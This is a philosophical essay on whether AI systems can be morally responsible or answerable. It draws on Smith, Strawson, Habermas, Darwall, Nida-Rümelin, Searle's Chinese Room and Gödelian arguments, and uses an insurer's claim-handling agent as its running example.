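# Can an AI System Answer for What It Says and Does? The Argument That Dialogue Presupposes Responsible Persons

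## What it means to be responsible and to answer for something

A person is morally responsible for something she did, believed or failed to do when others may praise her for it, blame her for it or ask her to explain herself. Philosophers have studied moral responsibility mostly in human adults. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the simple answer that the sort of creature who can be morally responsible is a normal human adult. Philosophers tend to defend that answer by pointing to psychological and metaphysical features of these adults, including free will, but one can also start from how people deal with one another.

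Computer systems that write letters, give advice and decide cases have reopened the question of whether a machine can answer for what it says and does. A person can now ask a machine why it reached a conclusion and get a fluent reply. Some philosophers hold that judging and arguing already presuppose persons who understand reasons and answer for what they say, and that no machine is such a person. Others think that the right internal organisation would be enough to make a machine responsible, or that much depends on how people treat it. These positions are hard to compare while "responsible" has several meanings.

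### Kinds of responsibility

A driver has an epileptic seizure at the wheel, and his car leaves the road and injures a pedestrian. In one version of the case he has never had a seizure before, and in another his doctor had told him a month earlier to stop driving.

| Kind | What it consists in | First seizure of his life | Seizure after the doctor's warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | The agent, or the agent's body, brings the harm about | Yes | Yes |
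| Attributability | The act expresses the agent's own character or values | No | Yes, for driving at all |
| Answerability | Others can properly ask the agent to justify the act | No | Yes, for driving at all |
| Accountability | Others can properly blame or sanction the agent, or make the agent repair the harm | No blame or sanction | Yes, unless he has an excuse |
| Legal liability | The law makes someone pay, or imposes a penalty | Varies by country; an insurer may have to pay | Very likely, perhaps with a criminal charge |

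In both versions, the seizure leads to the same injury in the same way. But the warned driver decided to drive despite knowing a strong reason not to, and he has to answer for that decision rather than for the swerve. Liability is partly a separate matter, since an insurer may owe the pedestrian money even if nobody did anything wrong.

### What it is to be answerable

Recent work on AI borrows its definition of answerability from the philosopher Angela Smith. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, Smith (2012) holds that a person is morally responsible for something when she is "open, in principle, to demands for justification regarding that thing". Such a demand makes sense only if the thing reflects her evaluative judgments, meaning what she takes to count for or against something. Beliefs, fears and oversights can reflect these judgments, as can deliberate acts. A man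 who forgets his friend's operation, for example, may show how little the friend matters to him. Height and heartbeat don't reflect a person's judgments, so someone who asks "Why are you so short?" is at most asking for an explanation, not a justification.

An explanation cites what caused something, while a justification cites reasons the speaker thinks made it right or reasonable. Engineers can fully explain why a bridge collapsed without anyone justifying the collapse. An owner can be furious with a dog for chewing up a sofa, and can train it not to do so again, without supposing that the dog could justify what it did.

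For Smith, answerability is a fact about the person that holds even when nobody asks for her reasons. Smith writes "in principle" because there may be no one present with the standing to ask. The person need not have reflected on her reasons or remember them, as long as she had some and others can reasonably expect her to defend them. She can also be answerable without being at fault, because she may have a good answer. In *Deep Responsibility*, Smith also distinguishes answerability from legal and professional penalties. She allows that penalties may be fair only if the person had a fair opportunity to avoid them, but a request for reasons does not need that condition.

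Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, apply the definition to people who put AI systems to work. When harm occurs, such a person can offer a justification, which denies that the conduct was a fault, or an excuse, which concedes the fault but gives a reason not to blame them. If neither is available, the person is open to blame. They add a condition of standing, under which particular people have the power to oblige someone to reply. One example is a student whose requests for supervision an automated secretary kept declining. The student keeps that power even if nobody can reconstruct what went on inside the software.

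Philosophers disagree about whether attributability, answerability and accountability are three different things. David Shoemaker, whose 2011 article Smith was answering, thought they were. He described a mother who cannot stop caring for her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. Shoemaker argued that her care is attributable to her because it shows who she is, but that she is not answerable for it because she has no reasons to offer for it. Smith doubts that the care lacks reasons, because a mother who had given the child up at birth and never seen him again would presumably not feel it. She admits that such examples will not settle the matter. Her better argument is that Shoemaker's test is too broad. If people are responsible for any trait that explains their motives and attitudes, then they are responsible for their obsessive-compulsive disorder, which hardly anyone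 believes.

Shoemaker and Smith disagree about accountability, using the example of a fictional couple, George and Martha. In one story, George gives Martha carnations every anniversary, though she dislikes them, and she is quietly disappointed. In another, he has several affairs, and she swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker sees two kinds of responsibility in these stories, while Smith sees one kind and two failures, one much more serious than the other. Smith notes that if Martha finally lost her temper over the carnations, nothing about George would have changed.

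This disagreement matters for machines. If Smith is right, a system that nobody can intelligibly ask for a justification is not fit to be blamed either, and calling its output cruel only describes it. If Shoemaker is right, a chatbot's cruelty might in principle be attributable to it, even though it lacks the capacity to answer for it. Smith's case against attributability without answerability seems to me strong but not conclusive, as she partly concedes.

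### Accountability before a forum

Students of government use "accountability" in a more institutional sense. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wanted a definition narrow enough to establish whether a given European agency is accountable.

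Bovens distinguishes being held to account from handing over information by the possibility of consequences. He avoids the word "sanction" because ombudsmen in many countries get people redress without any formal power to punish. Publishing documents is not enough for accountability, because openness need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. His actor can be an organisation as well as an individual, so the definition does not restrict accountability to human beings. Accountability in his sense is an arrangement that people can set up or neglect. An official may be answerable in Smith's sense for a decision that no forum ever examines.

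Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies this definition to AI and objects that today's systems are mostly free from questioning, discussion and sanction. In the working mechanism he describes, however, the forum will "pose questions about the AI to a responsible party", such as a developer or an operating company. That party is accountable for the AI system, and this arrangement could work perfectly well even if the system could not answer for anything itself. Kun's process ends with updates to the AI. Whether an update holds the system to account or simply repairs it depends on a distinction P. F. Strawson drew.

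### Participants and things to manage

Strawson (1962), in *Freedom and Resentment*, approached determinism through what he called reactive attitudes, such as resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings. These are responses to the goodwill or ill will that people show one another. If someone treads on my hand while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I would normally resent him only in the second case.

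Some pleas remove resentment by showing that an injury involved no ill will. Someone who says "He was pushed" or "He didn't know" still treats the man as a responsible adult. The same kind of plea is available to a driver who had no warning of his seizure. Someone who says "He's only a child" about a three-year-old who shoved his sister down a step is instead inviting others to see the agent himself differently.

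Strawson thought an "objective attitude" appropriate towards people whom such a plea covers. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe this as seeing them as needing to be "treated or managed". The attitude need not be cold, but The Open University's course material on Strawson notes that it makes some kinds of interaction impossible. Reasoning with someone is one of them, since a person who is only managing another chooses words for their effect. Parents do something in between when they ask the three-year-old why he pushed. They don't expect much of an answer, but they ask partly because being asked is how he learns to give one.

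### Language models, AI agents and the responsibility gap

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that turns an input text into probabilities for what comes next. In pretraining, developers run the network over huge quantities of text while an algorithm adjusts the numbers so that the network gives a higher probability to the word or word-fragment that follows. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, and each one is scored by human raters, by a second model that imitates their preferences, or by an automatic check such as whether a program runs. The algorithm then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. Nobody writes down the rules by which the finished model produces its words, and if a user asks why it gave an answer, the same process that produced the answer also produces the explanation.

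An AI agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop. The model proposes a step, and the program carries it out with a tool (a search, a payment, an email) and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the task is finished. Baum and colleagues describe an agent that sorts a research leader's correspondence, drafts replies and declines meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. She could check every action only by giving up the efficiency she deployed it for. Engineers use "agent" for this kind of software. Philosophers use the word for a being that acts, usually for reasons, and a program's being an agent in the engineers' sense doesn't show that it is one in the philosophers' sense.

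Learning machines raised a problem about responsibility well before language models became common. The operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for what it does when it runs as its manual describes, but can say he had no control if it explodes or its brakes fail. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that neither the manufacturer nor the operator of a learning machine can in principle predict what it will do, so neither can be morally responsible or liable for it. Society must then either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap, in which someone seems to owe an answer for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for owing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* treats the gap as a matter of degree, widening as technologies grow more complex and people control them less directly.

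Matthias's conclusion depends on the premise that responsibility requires prediction and control of the particular outcome. Baum and colleagues reject this premise for answerability. They argue that someone whose role obliges her to guard against a type of harm had an earlier opportunity to take precautions, so she owes an account even of a harm that she could not foresee and did not culpably cause. On this view, several parties may each owe a full answer, and who must pay compensation is a separate question. The reply is persuasive about answerability, and what remains of Matthias's gap is mainly a gap in blame. Even where a gap remains, that is no reason to think that the machine is responsible.

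### A refused claim

Suppose an insurer uses an AI agent to handle household claims. A woman reports that a burst pipe has ruined her kitchen floor. The agent processes her form, her photographs and the policy, then refuses the claim, giving the reason that the damage came from a slow leak, which the policy excludes. She replies that her plumber found a fresh break in the pipe, and asks the agent to defend its decision.

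The agent might reply that staining in the photographs raised the model's estimate of a slow leak, which explains the refusal. Or it might reply that such stains take weeks to form, so a pipe that broke overnight cannot have made them. This second reply has the form of a justification, and the claimant can dispute it. It remains open whether the agent has justified anything or has only produced text that a person could use to do so. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that European data protection law provides for a "right to explanation" of automated decisions, though the scope of this right is disputed. Müller also notes that expecting an AI to explain its own reasoning would require far more moral autonomy than people currently attribute to such systems. Meanwhile, the claimant can go to an ombudsman or a court, where the insurer will have to answer for the refusal.

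Her exchange with the agent raises three questions that discussions of AI often fail to separate: whether this agent is answerable to her, whether any system now in use is, and whether any machine could be. The first two are partly empirical. It helps to know whether the agent changes its verdict when she offers a better reason and keeps to it when she merely insists. Tests of current products cannot settle the third question on their own, because those products may fail for reasons peculiar to them or succeed by imitation. A philosopher who denies that any machine could be answerable has to identify something that every machine must lack.

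Whether people should treat the agent as if it were answerable is a practical question. Doing so might improve the reasons that claimants receive. But it might also help the insurer by delaying complaints to the ombudsman while claimants argue with the software. Someone could consistently believe that answerable machines are possible, that none exists yet, and that pretending one does is harmful.

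Deserving moral concern is different from being answerable. A newborn baby deserves a great deal of concern but owes nobody an answer, and the same is true of a dog. A company may have to justify itself to a regulator, although few people think it can suffer. Evidence that an AI system had feelings would bear on how people ought to treat it, but would not show that it could defend a decision to refuse a claim.

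## The argument that speakers must presuppose reason and answerability

The claimant with the ruined kitchen floor gave the insurer's agent a reason and asked for one in return. Some philosophers think that anyone who does this takes a good deal for granted about herself and whoever she is talking to, even if she has not thought about it. Similarly, someone who posts a letter takes it for granted that there is a postal service, since posting it would otherwise be pointless.

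### Contradicting oneself by arguing

The German philosophers Jürgen Habermas and Karl-Otto Apel gave the name "performative contradiction" to a conflict between what a speaker states and what the speaker must presuppose to state it. They credited the idea to Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 study of Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". Descartes could not assert "I do not exist" without showing it to be false, even though the sentence is not contradictory in itself, since he might never have been born.

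Suppose a psychologist gives a lecture arguing that no one ever believes anything for a reason. She describes experiments in which people explain their choices by citing things that cannot have influenced them. She concludes that people know nothing about the causes of their beliefs and make up the reasons afterwards. Someone in the audience asks why she believes this. If she points to the experiments, she is offering them as her reason, so she holds at least one belief for a reason. If she says the experiments had nothing to do with it, the audience can ignore them too. She also hopes her listeners will change their minds because of what she has told them, but her theory implies that nobody ever does this.

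This doesn't prove her theory false. The theory conflicts with her arguing for it, but it might be true in a world where nobody argued. She would also avoid the conflict if she claimed only that people often mistake their reasons, which is the most her experiments could support anyway. Or she could argue as the ancient sceptics did, entirely from her listeners' premises, telling them that the evidence they trust supports the theory while asserting nothing herself. The charge of performative contradiction applies only to someone who asserts the theory and stands by the argument for it.

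### What speakers undertake to defend

Habermas thought that speakers take on obligations of this kind all the time. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), he imagined a professor asking a student in his seminar to fetch him a glass of water. The student might refuse on the grounds that he is not the professor's servant, that the professor only wants to embarrass him in front of the others, or that the nearest tap is too far away. These refusals challenge, in turn, the rightness of the request, the professor's sincerity, and his assumptions about the facts, all of which he had implicitly undertaken to defend. Habermas called these undertakings validity claims.

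Usually nobody challenges the claims a speaker makes. *Demo or Practice*, a study of a method for modelling organisations that borrows from Habermas, gives the example of a tennis umpire who calls a ball out when it was in. He may be sincere, and he has the right to make the call, but the call is false. If neither player questions it, the game goes on.

For Habermas, a speaker who makes a validity claim gives a kind of guarantee that she could support it with reasons if asked. That makes her answerable in roughly Smith's sense, although Smith would also hold people answerable for beliefs they have never voiced. A liar gives the guarantee too, and his lie works only because the hearer relies on it. Habermas noticed that it sounds odd to say "I convinced her by lying", because convincing someone, unlike tricking her into a belief, means leaving the matter to reasons she can examine.

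Apel drew the stronger conclusion that whoever argues has already accepted the norms of argument. He counted a presupposition as basic if nobody can dispute it without a performative contradiction and nobody can prove it without assuming it. For example, a man who announces that he owes nobody any reasons has to give some if he wants others to take his position seriously. Nor could anyone prove to him that he ought to listen to reasons, because he would have to listen to reasons to follow the proof. Apel thought that the norms of argument included truthfulness and the equal standing of everyone who might join the argument. He hoped to find in them an ultimate foundation for ethics, and he held that they bind even a solitary thinker, who is in effect arguing with herself.

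Habermas did not think an ultimate foundation was available. He thought a philosopher's list of what arguers presuppose is a theory and may contain mistakes. He also denied that the norms people accept while arguing automatically govern what they do afterwards.

His caution was justified, because it is easy to include too many presuppositions. Hans-Hermann Hoppe, a libertarian economist, claims that anyone who argues against self-ownership commits a performative contradiction, since she has to control her own body in order to argue. But using something does not commit a person to thinking she owns it. Someone speaking into a borrowed microphone can argue against private ownership of microphones without contradicting herself. The argument about machines requires only that people who argue treat reasons as bearing on what to believe, and that they stand by what they say.

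### What a demand takes for granted

Habermas and Apel focus on what a speaker must accept about her own part in the exchange. Stephen Darwall, an American moral philosopher, says more about the person she addresses. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), he examines the perspective you and I take when we make and acknowledge claims on each other's conduct.

In one of Darwall's examples, which Schaab discusses in *Kant and the Second Person* using the names Arnold and Bella, Arnold is standing on Bella's foot. Bella might offer him money to move, or threaten to kick him. Darwall calls this "goading", because it appeals to what Arnold already wants or fears. If she instead demands that he get off her foot, she wants him to move because she is entitled to demand it. That makes sense only if Arnold can recognise her authority, demand the same thing of himself, and act on that demand.

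Darwall describes these as conditions that must hold for a demand to give the kind of reason it purports to give. A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews uses the example of a sergeant who orders a private to do ten push-ups. If the sergeant belongs to the Red Army and the private to the White, the private has no reason to obey, except perhaps fear. If the sergeant's authority is real, the private is accountable to him and wrongs him by refusing. This accountability need not involve punishment. As Schaab explains, Darwall thinks blame and resentment come with "an implicit RSVP", because they invite the other person to respond.

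Darwall then argues for the much more ambitious claim that people who make demands on one another must presuppose that they are equals with a shared authority as free and rational persons. The reviewer asks why a person could not opt out of this practice, like Rousseau's solitary walker. That is a good question about Darwall's moral theory, but the argument about machines depends only on his more limited point about the competence of the person addressed.

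The argument also has to account for Darwall's concession that a being could act for reasons without being accountable to anyone. His "naïve practical reasoner" sees that some states of affairs are better than others and acts to bring them about, but never makes or accepts a demand. The reviewer suspects that many followers of Kant would deny that such a being is possible. If it is possible, understanding reasons does not require answering to others, so a philosopher who says that speakers presuppose both has to argue for each.

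### Reasons and the authorship of one's life

Julian Nida-Rümelin, a Munich philosopher and former German minister of state for culture, closely links reason and answerability. In *Philosophy as Theory of Reason* (2022), he describes reason as the capacity to deliberate and the willingness to be influenced by the result. He sees giving and taking reasons as a practice people grow up into and never choose from outside whether to join.

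He also explains that a justification between two people succeeds when one removes the other's doubt by appealing to things that neither of them doubts. For example, two walkers might disagree about whether a bridge ahead is open until one recalls that they both saw a tractor cross it ten minutes ago. The reminder settles the matter only if they also share much else, including a sense of what follows from what.

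Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld (2022), in *Digital Humanism*, hold that the essence of human freedom and responsibility is the ability to decide for good reasons. The book develops many of its points through films, including a scene from the *Matrix* series in which an oracle compares people to birds, which do what a program has set them to do. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld reply that birds merely behave, whereas people reflect on what they do and can therefore act. A person's decisions shape her character, as do her upbringing and habits, and to be the author of her life she must choose her ends as well as the means to them.

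This authorship extends to feelings. In *What is digital humanism*, Nida-Rümelin says that reasons affect emotional attitudes as well as judgements and actions. A man who admires a novelist for her originality has a reason to stop if he learns that she copied the book. This view is close to Smith's view that people can be answerable for attitudes they never chose.

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld say that friends must recognise each other as agents who have reasons for what they do. Each expects the other's motives to fit together and asks questions when they don't. Someone who always said what he thought his companion wanted to hear would not seem to have integrity.

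### The argument in numbered steps

The following argument combines ideas from Habermas, Apel and Darwall with Nida-Rümelin's. None of these philosophers states the whole argument in this form, and Habermas, Apel and Darwall did not devise their theories to exclude machines.

1. To judge or argue is to hold something to be so for reasons, and to be ready to defend it.
2. So (a) anyone who judges or argues must presuppose that she herself understands reasons, can be moved by them, and answers for what she says.
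3. To argue with someone, or to make a demand on him, is to try to get him to accept something because of the reasons for it.
4. So (b) anyone who argues with a partner must presuppose that he too understands reasons, can be moved by them, and answers for what he says.
5. Only a being with these capacities, that is, a person, can be a responsible agent.
6. But (c) machines lack these capacities.
7. So no machine can be a responsible agent.

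Steps 1 to 4 are about what people must presuppose when they argue, while step 6 is about what machines are like. The conclusion follows from steps 5 and 6 alone, so the first four steps contribute only if they help establish one of those two. They give some support to step 5 by explaining why reason and answerability matter so much to people who hold one another responsible. Whether they support step 6 is a separate question.

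Step 2 is plausible if one doesn't read too much into it, but Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld do. They hold that the result of weighing reasons must be open, so that if someone could predict every action before any deliberation, there would be no agents. But when a woman is deciding whether to take a job in another city, her brother may be able to predict that she will accept, because he knows how good the offer is and how sensible she is. She still can't treat the question as settled while she is deliberating, and his prediction doesn't make her reasons irrelevant, since it is partly based on them.

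Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld also use an argument of Karl Popper's. If people could predict everything they will know, they would know it already, and nothing would be left to discover. This is a good argument that a society can't foresee all its own discoveries, but it doesn't show that those discoveries have no sufficient causes. Many philosophers are compatibilists, who think that a person can act freely and responsibly even if earlier events determined what she does. A compatibilist who argues for this view is giving reasons and standing by them, which is consistent with the view itself. So (a) is a presupposition that reasons make a difference to what one believes, and it leaves open how they do so.

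### Can an unavoidable presupposition be false?

Philosophers call reasoning like that in steps 1 to 4 a transcendental argument, a method Kant made famous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments*, someone using it starts from something a sceptic will accept, such as that people make judgements, and argues that it could not be true unless something the sceptic doubts is also true.

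Barry Stroud raised the best-known objection in a 1968 article, also called *Transcendental Arguments*. He argued that a sceptic can reply to any proposed necessary condition of thought or speech that people need only believe the condition holds, whether or not it does. Stroud mostly discussed P. F. Strawson and Sydney Shoemaker, according to the abstract of *Stroud's Proposal for Removing the Threat of Skepticism*. (Sydney Shoemaker is not the David Shoemaker who disagreed with Smith.) Strawson had argued that people can think of objects as continuing to exist unobserved only if they have ways of telling that an object they see now is one they saw before. Stroud replied that they might have methods that satisfied them completely even if the objects stopped existing when unobserved.

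Strawson could close the gap by adding that a claim makes sense only if people can find out whether it is true. But the rest of his argument would then be unnecessary. The lecture handout *Part II Metaphysics* explains that this principle would answer the sceptic on its own, because a doubt that nobody could ever settle would be meaningless.

Stroud's point implies that the psychologist may have to believe that she holds her theory for reasons and yet be wrong about it, and so may everyone else. One could reply by looking for presuppositions that a thinker could not be wrong about. If a woman believes that she has beliefs, for example, then she has at least one. But a thinker can be wrong about believing something for reasons. A manager may be certain that she turned down a candidate because of his weak references when it was really because of his accent.

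A colleague might discover the manager's mistake by finding that she had hired three other people with equally weak references, all of whom spoke as she does. He would then have a reason to think she was wrong, and would be relying on his own ability to respond to that reason. A mistake about one's reasons in a particular case can be discovered this way, but nobody could have a reason to believe that everybody is always mistaken about their reasons. Stroud's point is that this might still be true.

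Many later philosophers have settled for a conclusion of about this strength. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments* describes updated versions with more modest goals than Kant's. They may show, for instance, that people cannot coherently give up a certain belief, without claiming to prove it true. Strawson came to think that some beliefs are so natural to human beings that neither proof nor doubt affects them. His critics complained that this leaves the sceptic unanswered. D'Oro, in *To Reply, or Not to Reply, That Is the Question*, reports a consensus that there are options besides refuting the sceptic or ignoring him.

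Nida-Rümelin holds that one can doubt something only by leaving many other things undoubted. He regards doubt without that limit as an intellectual game, and he doesn't try to refute a sceptic who doubts everything. Darwall takes scepticism more seriously. After setting out what people presuppose when they make demands, he asks whether the whole practice might be an illusion. He answers that the reasons involved in such demands are compatible with the leading theories of what a reason for action is. The reviewer objects that compatibility with current theories doesn't explain how another person's expectations can have a valid claim on what I decide to do.

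For (a), the modest conclusion is enough. People who disagree about whether machines can be responsible nearly all agree that human beings can believe and do things for reasons, so neither side has to refute a sceptic who denies it. The modest conclusion is not enough for (b), because people do make mistakes about their partners. For example, a man rings his sister, hears her say "Hello?" and spends half a minute explaining why he can't come on Sunday before he realises that he is talking to her voicemail. He had presupposed a partner who could understand him when there was no partner at all.

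Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld discuss a more elaborate story of the same kind, the film *Ex Machina*. A young programmer, Caleb, comes to believe that a robot named Ava loves him. He helps her escape, and she leaves him locked in a room to die. On their reading, Ava has no feelings, and Caleb's fatal mistake was to believe her expressions of feeling were genuine. He had presupposed everything about her that one person presupposes about another. If they are right about the film, a presupposition about a conversation partner may be sincere and still false.

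### Arguing with a book, an imagined opponent or a chatbot

People who argue also probably do not always presuppose as much about a partner as (b) requires. A student who writes objections in the margin of a book by Plato does not suppose that the book understands them. If she is arguing with anyone, it is with Plato, who was a person but cannot reply, or with other readers who might take his side. A barrister rehearsing for a trial thinks of the best objections she can for the other side and then answers them. She plays both parts, so (b) adds nothing to (a). Apel could accept both cases, because he holds that even a solitary thinker addresses everyone who might join the argument.

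Chatbots are a harder case. A book does not give a new reply when the student objects, and the barrister knows where her imaginary opponent's arguments come from, but a chatbot produces answers that its user has not thought of, and they are often relevant. Yet the user need not be trying to convince it. She may be using it to find the weak places in an essay, much as a chess player uses a program to test an opening. The woman with the ruined floor may write "My plumber found a fresh break" only because she expects those words to get her claim paid. Although she is offering a good reason, this is closer to Darwall's goading than to his demands.

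*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) distinguishes between taking up an utterance in a conversation and being a participant who can reason with others. It argues that a language model can produce utterances that enter a conversation without having any understanding or intention of its own, and that the exchange keeps going because human beings take up the words, question them and correct them. If this is right, a person can have a long and productive exchange of arguments with a chatbot without presupposing anything about its reason or answerability.

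Claim (b) would still be too strong if a defender restricted it to sincere attempts to convince someone, on the grounds that these are not cases of arguing *with* a partner in the full sense. Suppose a daughter explains to her father, who has dementia, why he must not drive any more. On some days he follows her and on others he doesn't, and she cannot tell which kind of day this is. Trying to do something requires only that a person not regard it as hopeless, so she can sincerely try to convince him while hoping, rather than presupposing, that he can understand her reasons.

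So (b) can require at most that someone who argues sincerely does not rule out that her partner understands her. Answerability may also be partial, as it is for a three-year-old whose parents ask him why he pushed his sister. A user who has no idea whether a chatbot understands anything could therefore argue with it sincerely without contradicting herself.

Defenders of the whole argument have good reason to welcome Stroud's objection to (b). Some users argue with chatbots in earnest and are convinced that the chatbot understands them. Nida-Rümelin complains that people treat ChatGPT as if it really understood their questions. If the unavoidable presuppositions of argument had to be true, any chatbot with such a user would understand reasons and answer for what it said. Anyone who believes that machines lack reason has to reject that conclusion and say that these users have presupposed something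 false, which requires evidence about chatbots.

### Why the claim about machines needs its own support

Whether a claim is a performative contradiction depends on who is speaking and whom the claim is about. Even if a person cannot deny human reason without refuting herself, it does not follow that she refutes herself by affirming machine reason.

| Who makes the claim | What is claimed | Is there a performative contradiction? |
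|---|---|---|
| A human being | No human being understands reasons | Yes, because the speaker is one of those she describes |
| A human being | Some machine understands reasons | No |
| A human being | No machine understands reasons | No |
| A human being | Human beings are machines, and no machine understands reasons | Yes, because the two claims together cover the speaker |
| A chatbot | No machine understands reasons | Only if the chatbot is really asserting something, which is what the two sides dispute |

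An engineer who argues that her system understands reasons presupposes that she and her audience understand them. Her claim that the system does as well is consistent with that presupposition. She may be badly wrong about the system, but one would have to examine it to find out.

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld accuse people like the engineer of inconsistency. They write that people who claim computers can't be distinguished from human brains still switch their computers off when they no longer need them, and throw them away without regret. They think the claim survives only in philosophy seminars because nobody lives by it. This charge would apply to someone who believed that her laptop was a person, but the engineer may think that one very unusual system understands reasons and that her laptop does not. If she treated that system badly, that would make her callous or hypocritical, but it wouldn't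 show that her view was false. People have often failed to treat other human beings as their own principles required, and the principles were no less sound for it.

One of Nida-Rümelin's warnings offers a more serious way to connect the two halves of the argument. She says that people who come to see themselves as digital machines would have to give up the ideas of genuine deliberation and personal responsibility. The engineer who promotes machines would then end up demoting human beings, herself included, and would be in the psychologist's position. But this follows only if a machine cannot deliberate. Someone who thinks that a machine could deliberate can also think that human beings are machines of a kind and that they deliberate constantly. To show that the engineer contradicts herself, Nida-Rümelin has to assume (c), which the engineer denies.

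Nida-Rümelin, a director at the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt), and his colleagues there state (c) in more than one way. A bidt project description says that even complex AI systems lack the degree of reason, freedom and autonomy that responsibility requires, and rejects the idea of an "e-person" on that ground. The word "degree" suggests that a system could have more or less of these things. In an interview for bidt's *Digital Humanism*, Nida-Rümelin says without qualification that machines do not understand the meaning of concepts and that human beings alone bear responsibility. His colleague Klaus Staudacher is more guarded in the same interview. He warns against ascribing abilities to AI that it does not have, "at least not today", and says that no machine will weigh reasons for us as long as artificial intelligence is based on algorithms.

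These are different claims, and Staudacher's remark about today is too weak to support step 7, which covers every possible machine. In *Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI*, Nida-Rümelin tries to establish (c) for all computers, but with arguments about what computation is, which do not rely on what people presuppose when they talk to one another.

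## The claim that machines do not judge

Nida-Rümelin rejects two claims about computation, which he calls strong and weak AI. Strong AI is the claim that human thought does not differ in kind from what goes on in a computer. Weak AI is the claim that computers could simulate all human thinking, whether or not they would then be thinking themselves. The American philosopher John Searle introduced both terms, but Nagl (2022) reports in *Digital Technology* that by weak AI Searle meant only that computers are very powerful tools. Nida-Rümelin uses two of Searle's arguments against strong AI and a theorem of Kurt Gödel's against weak AI.

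### The Chinese Room

In 1980 Searle asked his readers to imagine a person who cannot read Chinese, locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. People outside pass in a second batch and then a third, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and handing certain symbols back. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions about the story, and they call the rules a program. The person inside knows none of this, but she becomes so good at following the rules that her replies look exactly like a native speaker's.

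She still understands no Chinese. A computer running the program would only do what she does, so Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. *Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI* lists what the room lacks. A Chinese speaker refers to things with her words, uses them to achieve something, and forms expectations from what she hears. If the insurer's agent is like the room, it can produce a good sentence about a burst pipe without having any pipe in mind.

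The best-known answer to Searle, the systems reply, is that the whole system of person, rules and stored symbols might understand Chinese even if the person doesn't. In the same way, a Chinese speaker understands Chinese although no single neuron in the speaker's head does. Searle responded that the person in the room could memorise the rules, throw away the paper and work outdoors. She would then be the whole system, he argued, and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

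This assumes that she would know if anything in her understood Chinese. If someone asked her in English what the story was about, she would have no idea, although the Chinese replies she writes describe it correctly and may express opinions about it that she doesn't share. One could describe her as two minds sharing a brain, and the thought experiment gives no reason to prefer Searle's description.

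Searle shows that fluent answers don't prove understanding, because a system might produce them without understanding anything. This weakens the argument that a chatbot understands because it is fluent, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot fails to understand. Searle also thought that some machines can think. He regarded brains as biological machines, and he held that an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain would think too. He denied only that running the right program would be enough to make an artefact think.

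### Whether a computer has any syntax

The Chinese Room argument assumes that a computer at least manipulates symbols according to formal rules (syntax). In 1990 Searle denied even that. A computer contains only electrical states. People count one voltage as a 1 and another as a 0, and by that convention they treat a series of voltages as a calculation. Searle claimed that with a suitable convention one could treat the moving molecules in the wall behind him as running WordStar, a word processor of the time. Nida-Rümelin calls this argument "radical, simple, and accurate". He infers that a computer is just an object that physics can describe completely without referring to grammar or logical rules.

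But someone who wanted to find WordStar in the wall would have to match molecules to steps of the program afterward, and the match would break down once she asked what would have happened had the user pressed a different key. In a real computer, pressing a different key changes the later states in the way the program requires. People chose what the symbols stand for, but that pattern of dependence is a physical fact about the machine, whether or not anyone is watching.

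Physics doesn't include beliefs or reasons either, and brains are physical objects. If a complete physical description of a thing rules out understanding, then people can't understand either, unless physics cannot describe them completely. Nida-Rümelin does deny that human beings are machines, but then his conclusion depends on that denial rather than on the physical description of computers. The argument also fits badly with his use of Gödel, which assumes that an algorithm really governs the computer. If a computer follows an algorithm only because its users interpret it that way, the limits of algorithms need not apply to the computer.

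### Gödel's theorem

Nida-Rümelin writes that there is no algorithm for writing proofs even in first-order predicate logic, the logic of "all" and "some", and that the fundamental reason is Gödel's incompleteness theorem. This conflates three questions that logicians treat separately.

| Question | Answer | Who established it |
|---|---|---|
| Can a consistent set of axioms, with proofs that a machine can check, settle every statement of arithmetic? | No, it always leaves some statements that it neither proves nor refutes (incompleteness) | Gödel in 1931, with an improvement by Rosser in 1936 |
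| Can a procedure tell, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is logically valid? | No (undecidability) | Church and Turing in 1936 |
| Can a procedure find a proof of every valid statement of first-order logic? | Yes, though it may take impossibly long, and it may run for ever if the statement is not valid | This follows from Gödel's completeness theorem of 1930 |

An algorithm can find proofs in first-order logic by generating every possible proof in order of length and stopping when one ends with the statement to be proved. No program can recognise every case in which no proof exists, but nobody has shown that human beings can either.

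The Oxford philosopher John Lucas, whom Nida-Rümelin cites, made a better argument in 1961. For any machine that proves statements of arithmetic and never contradicts itself, Gödel's method produces a sentence that amounts to "This machine cannot prove this sentence". The machine cannot prove the sentence without contradicting itself, so the sentence is true. A mathematician who follows this reasoning can see a truth that the machine cannot prove. Lucas concluded that no machine could be an adequate model of the human mind.

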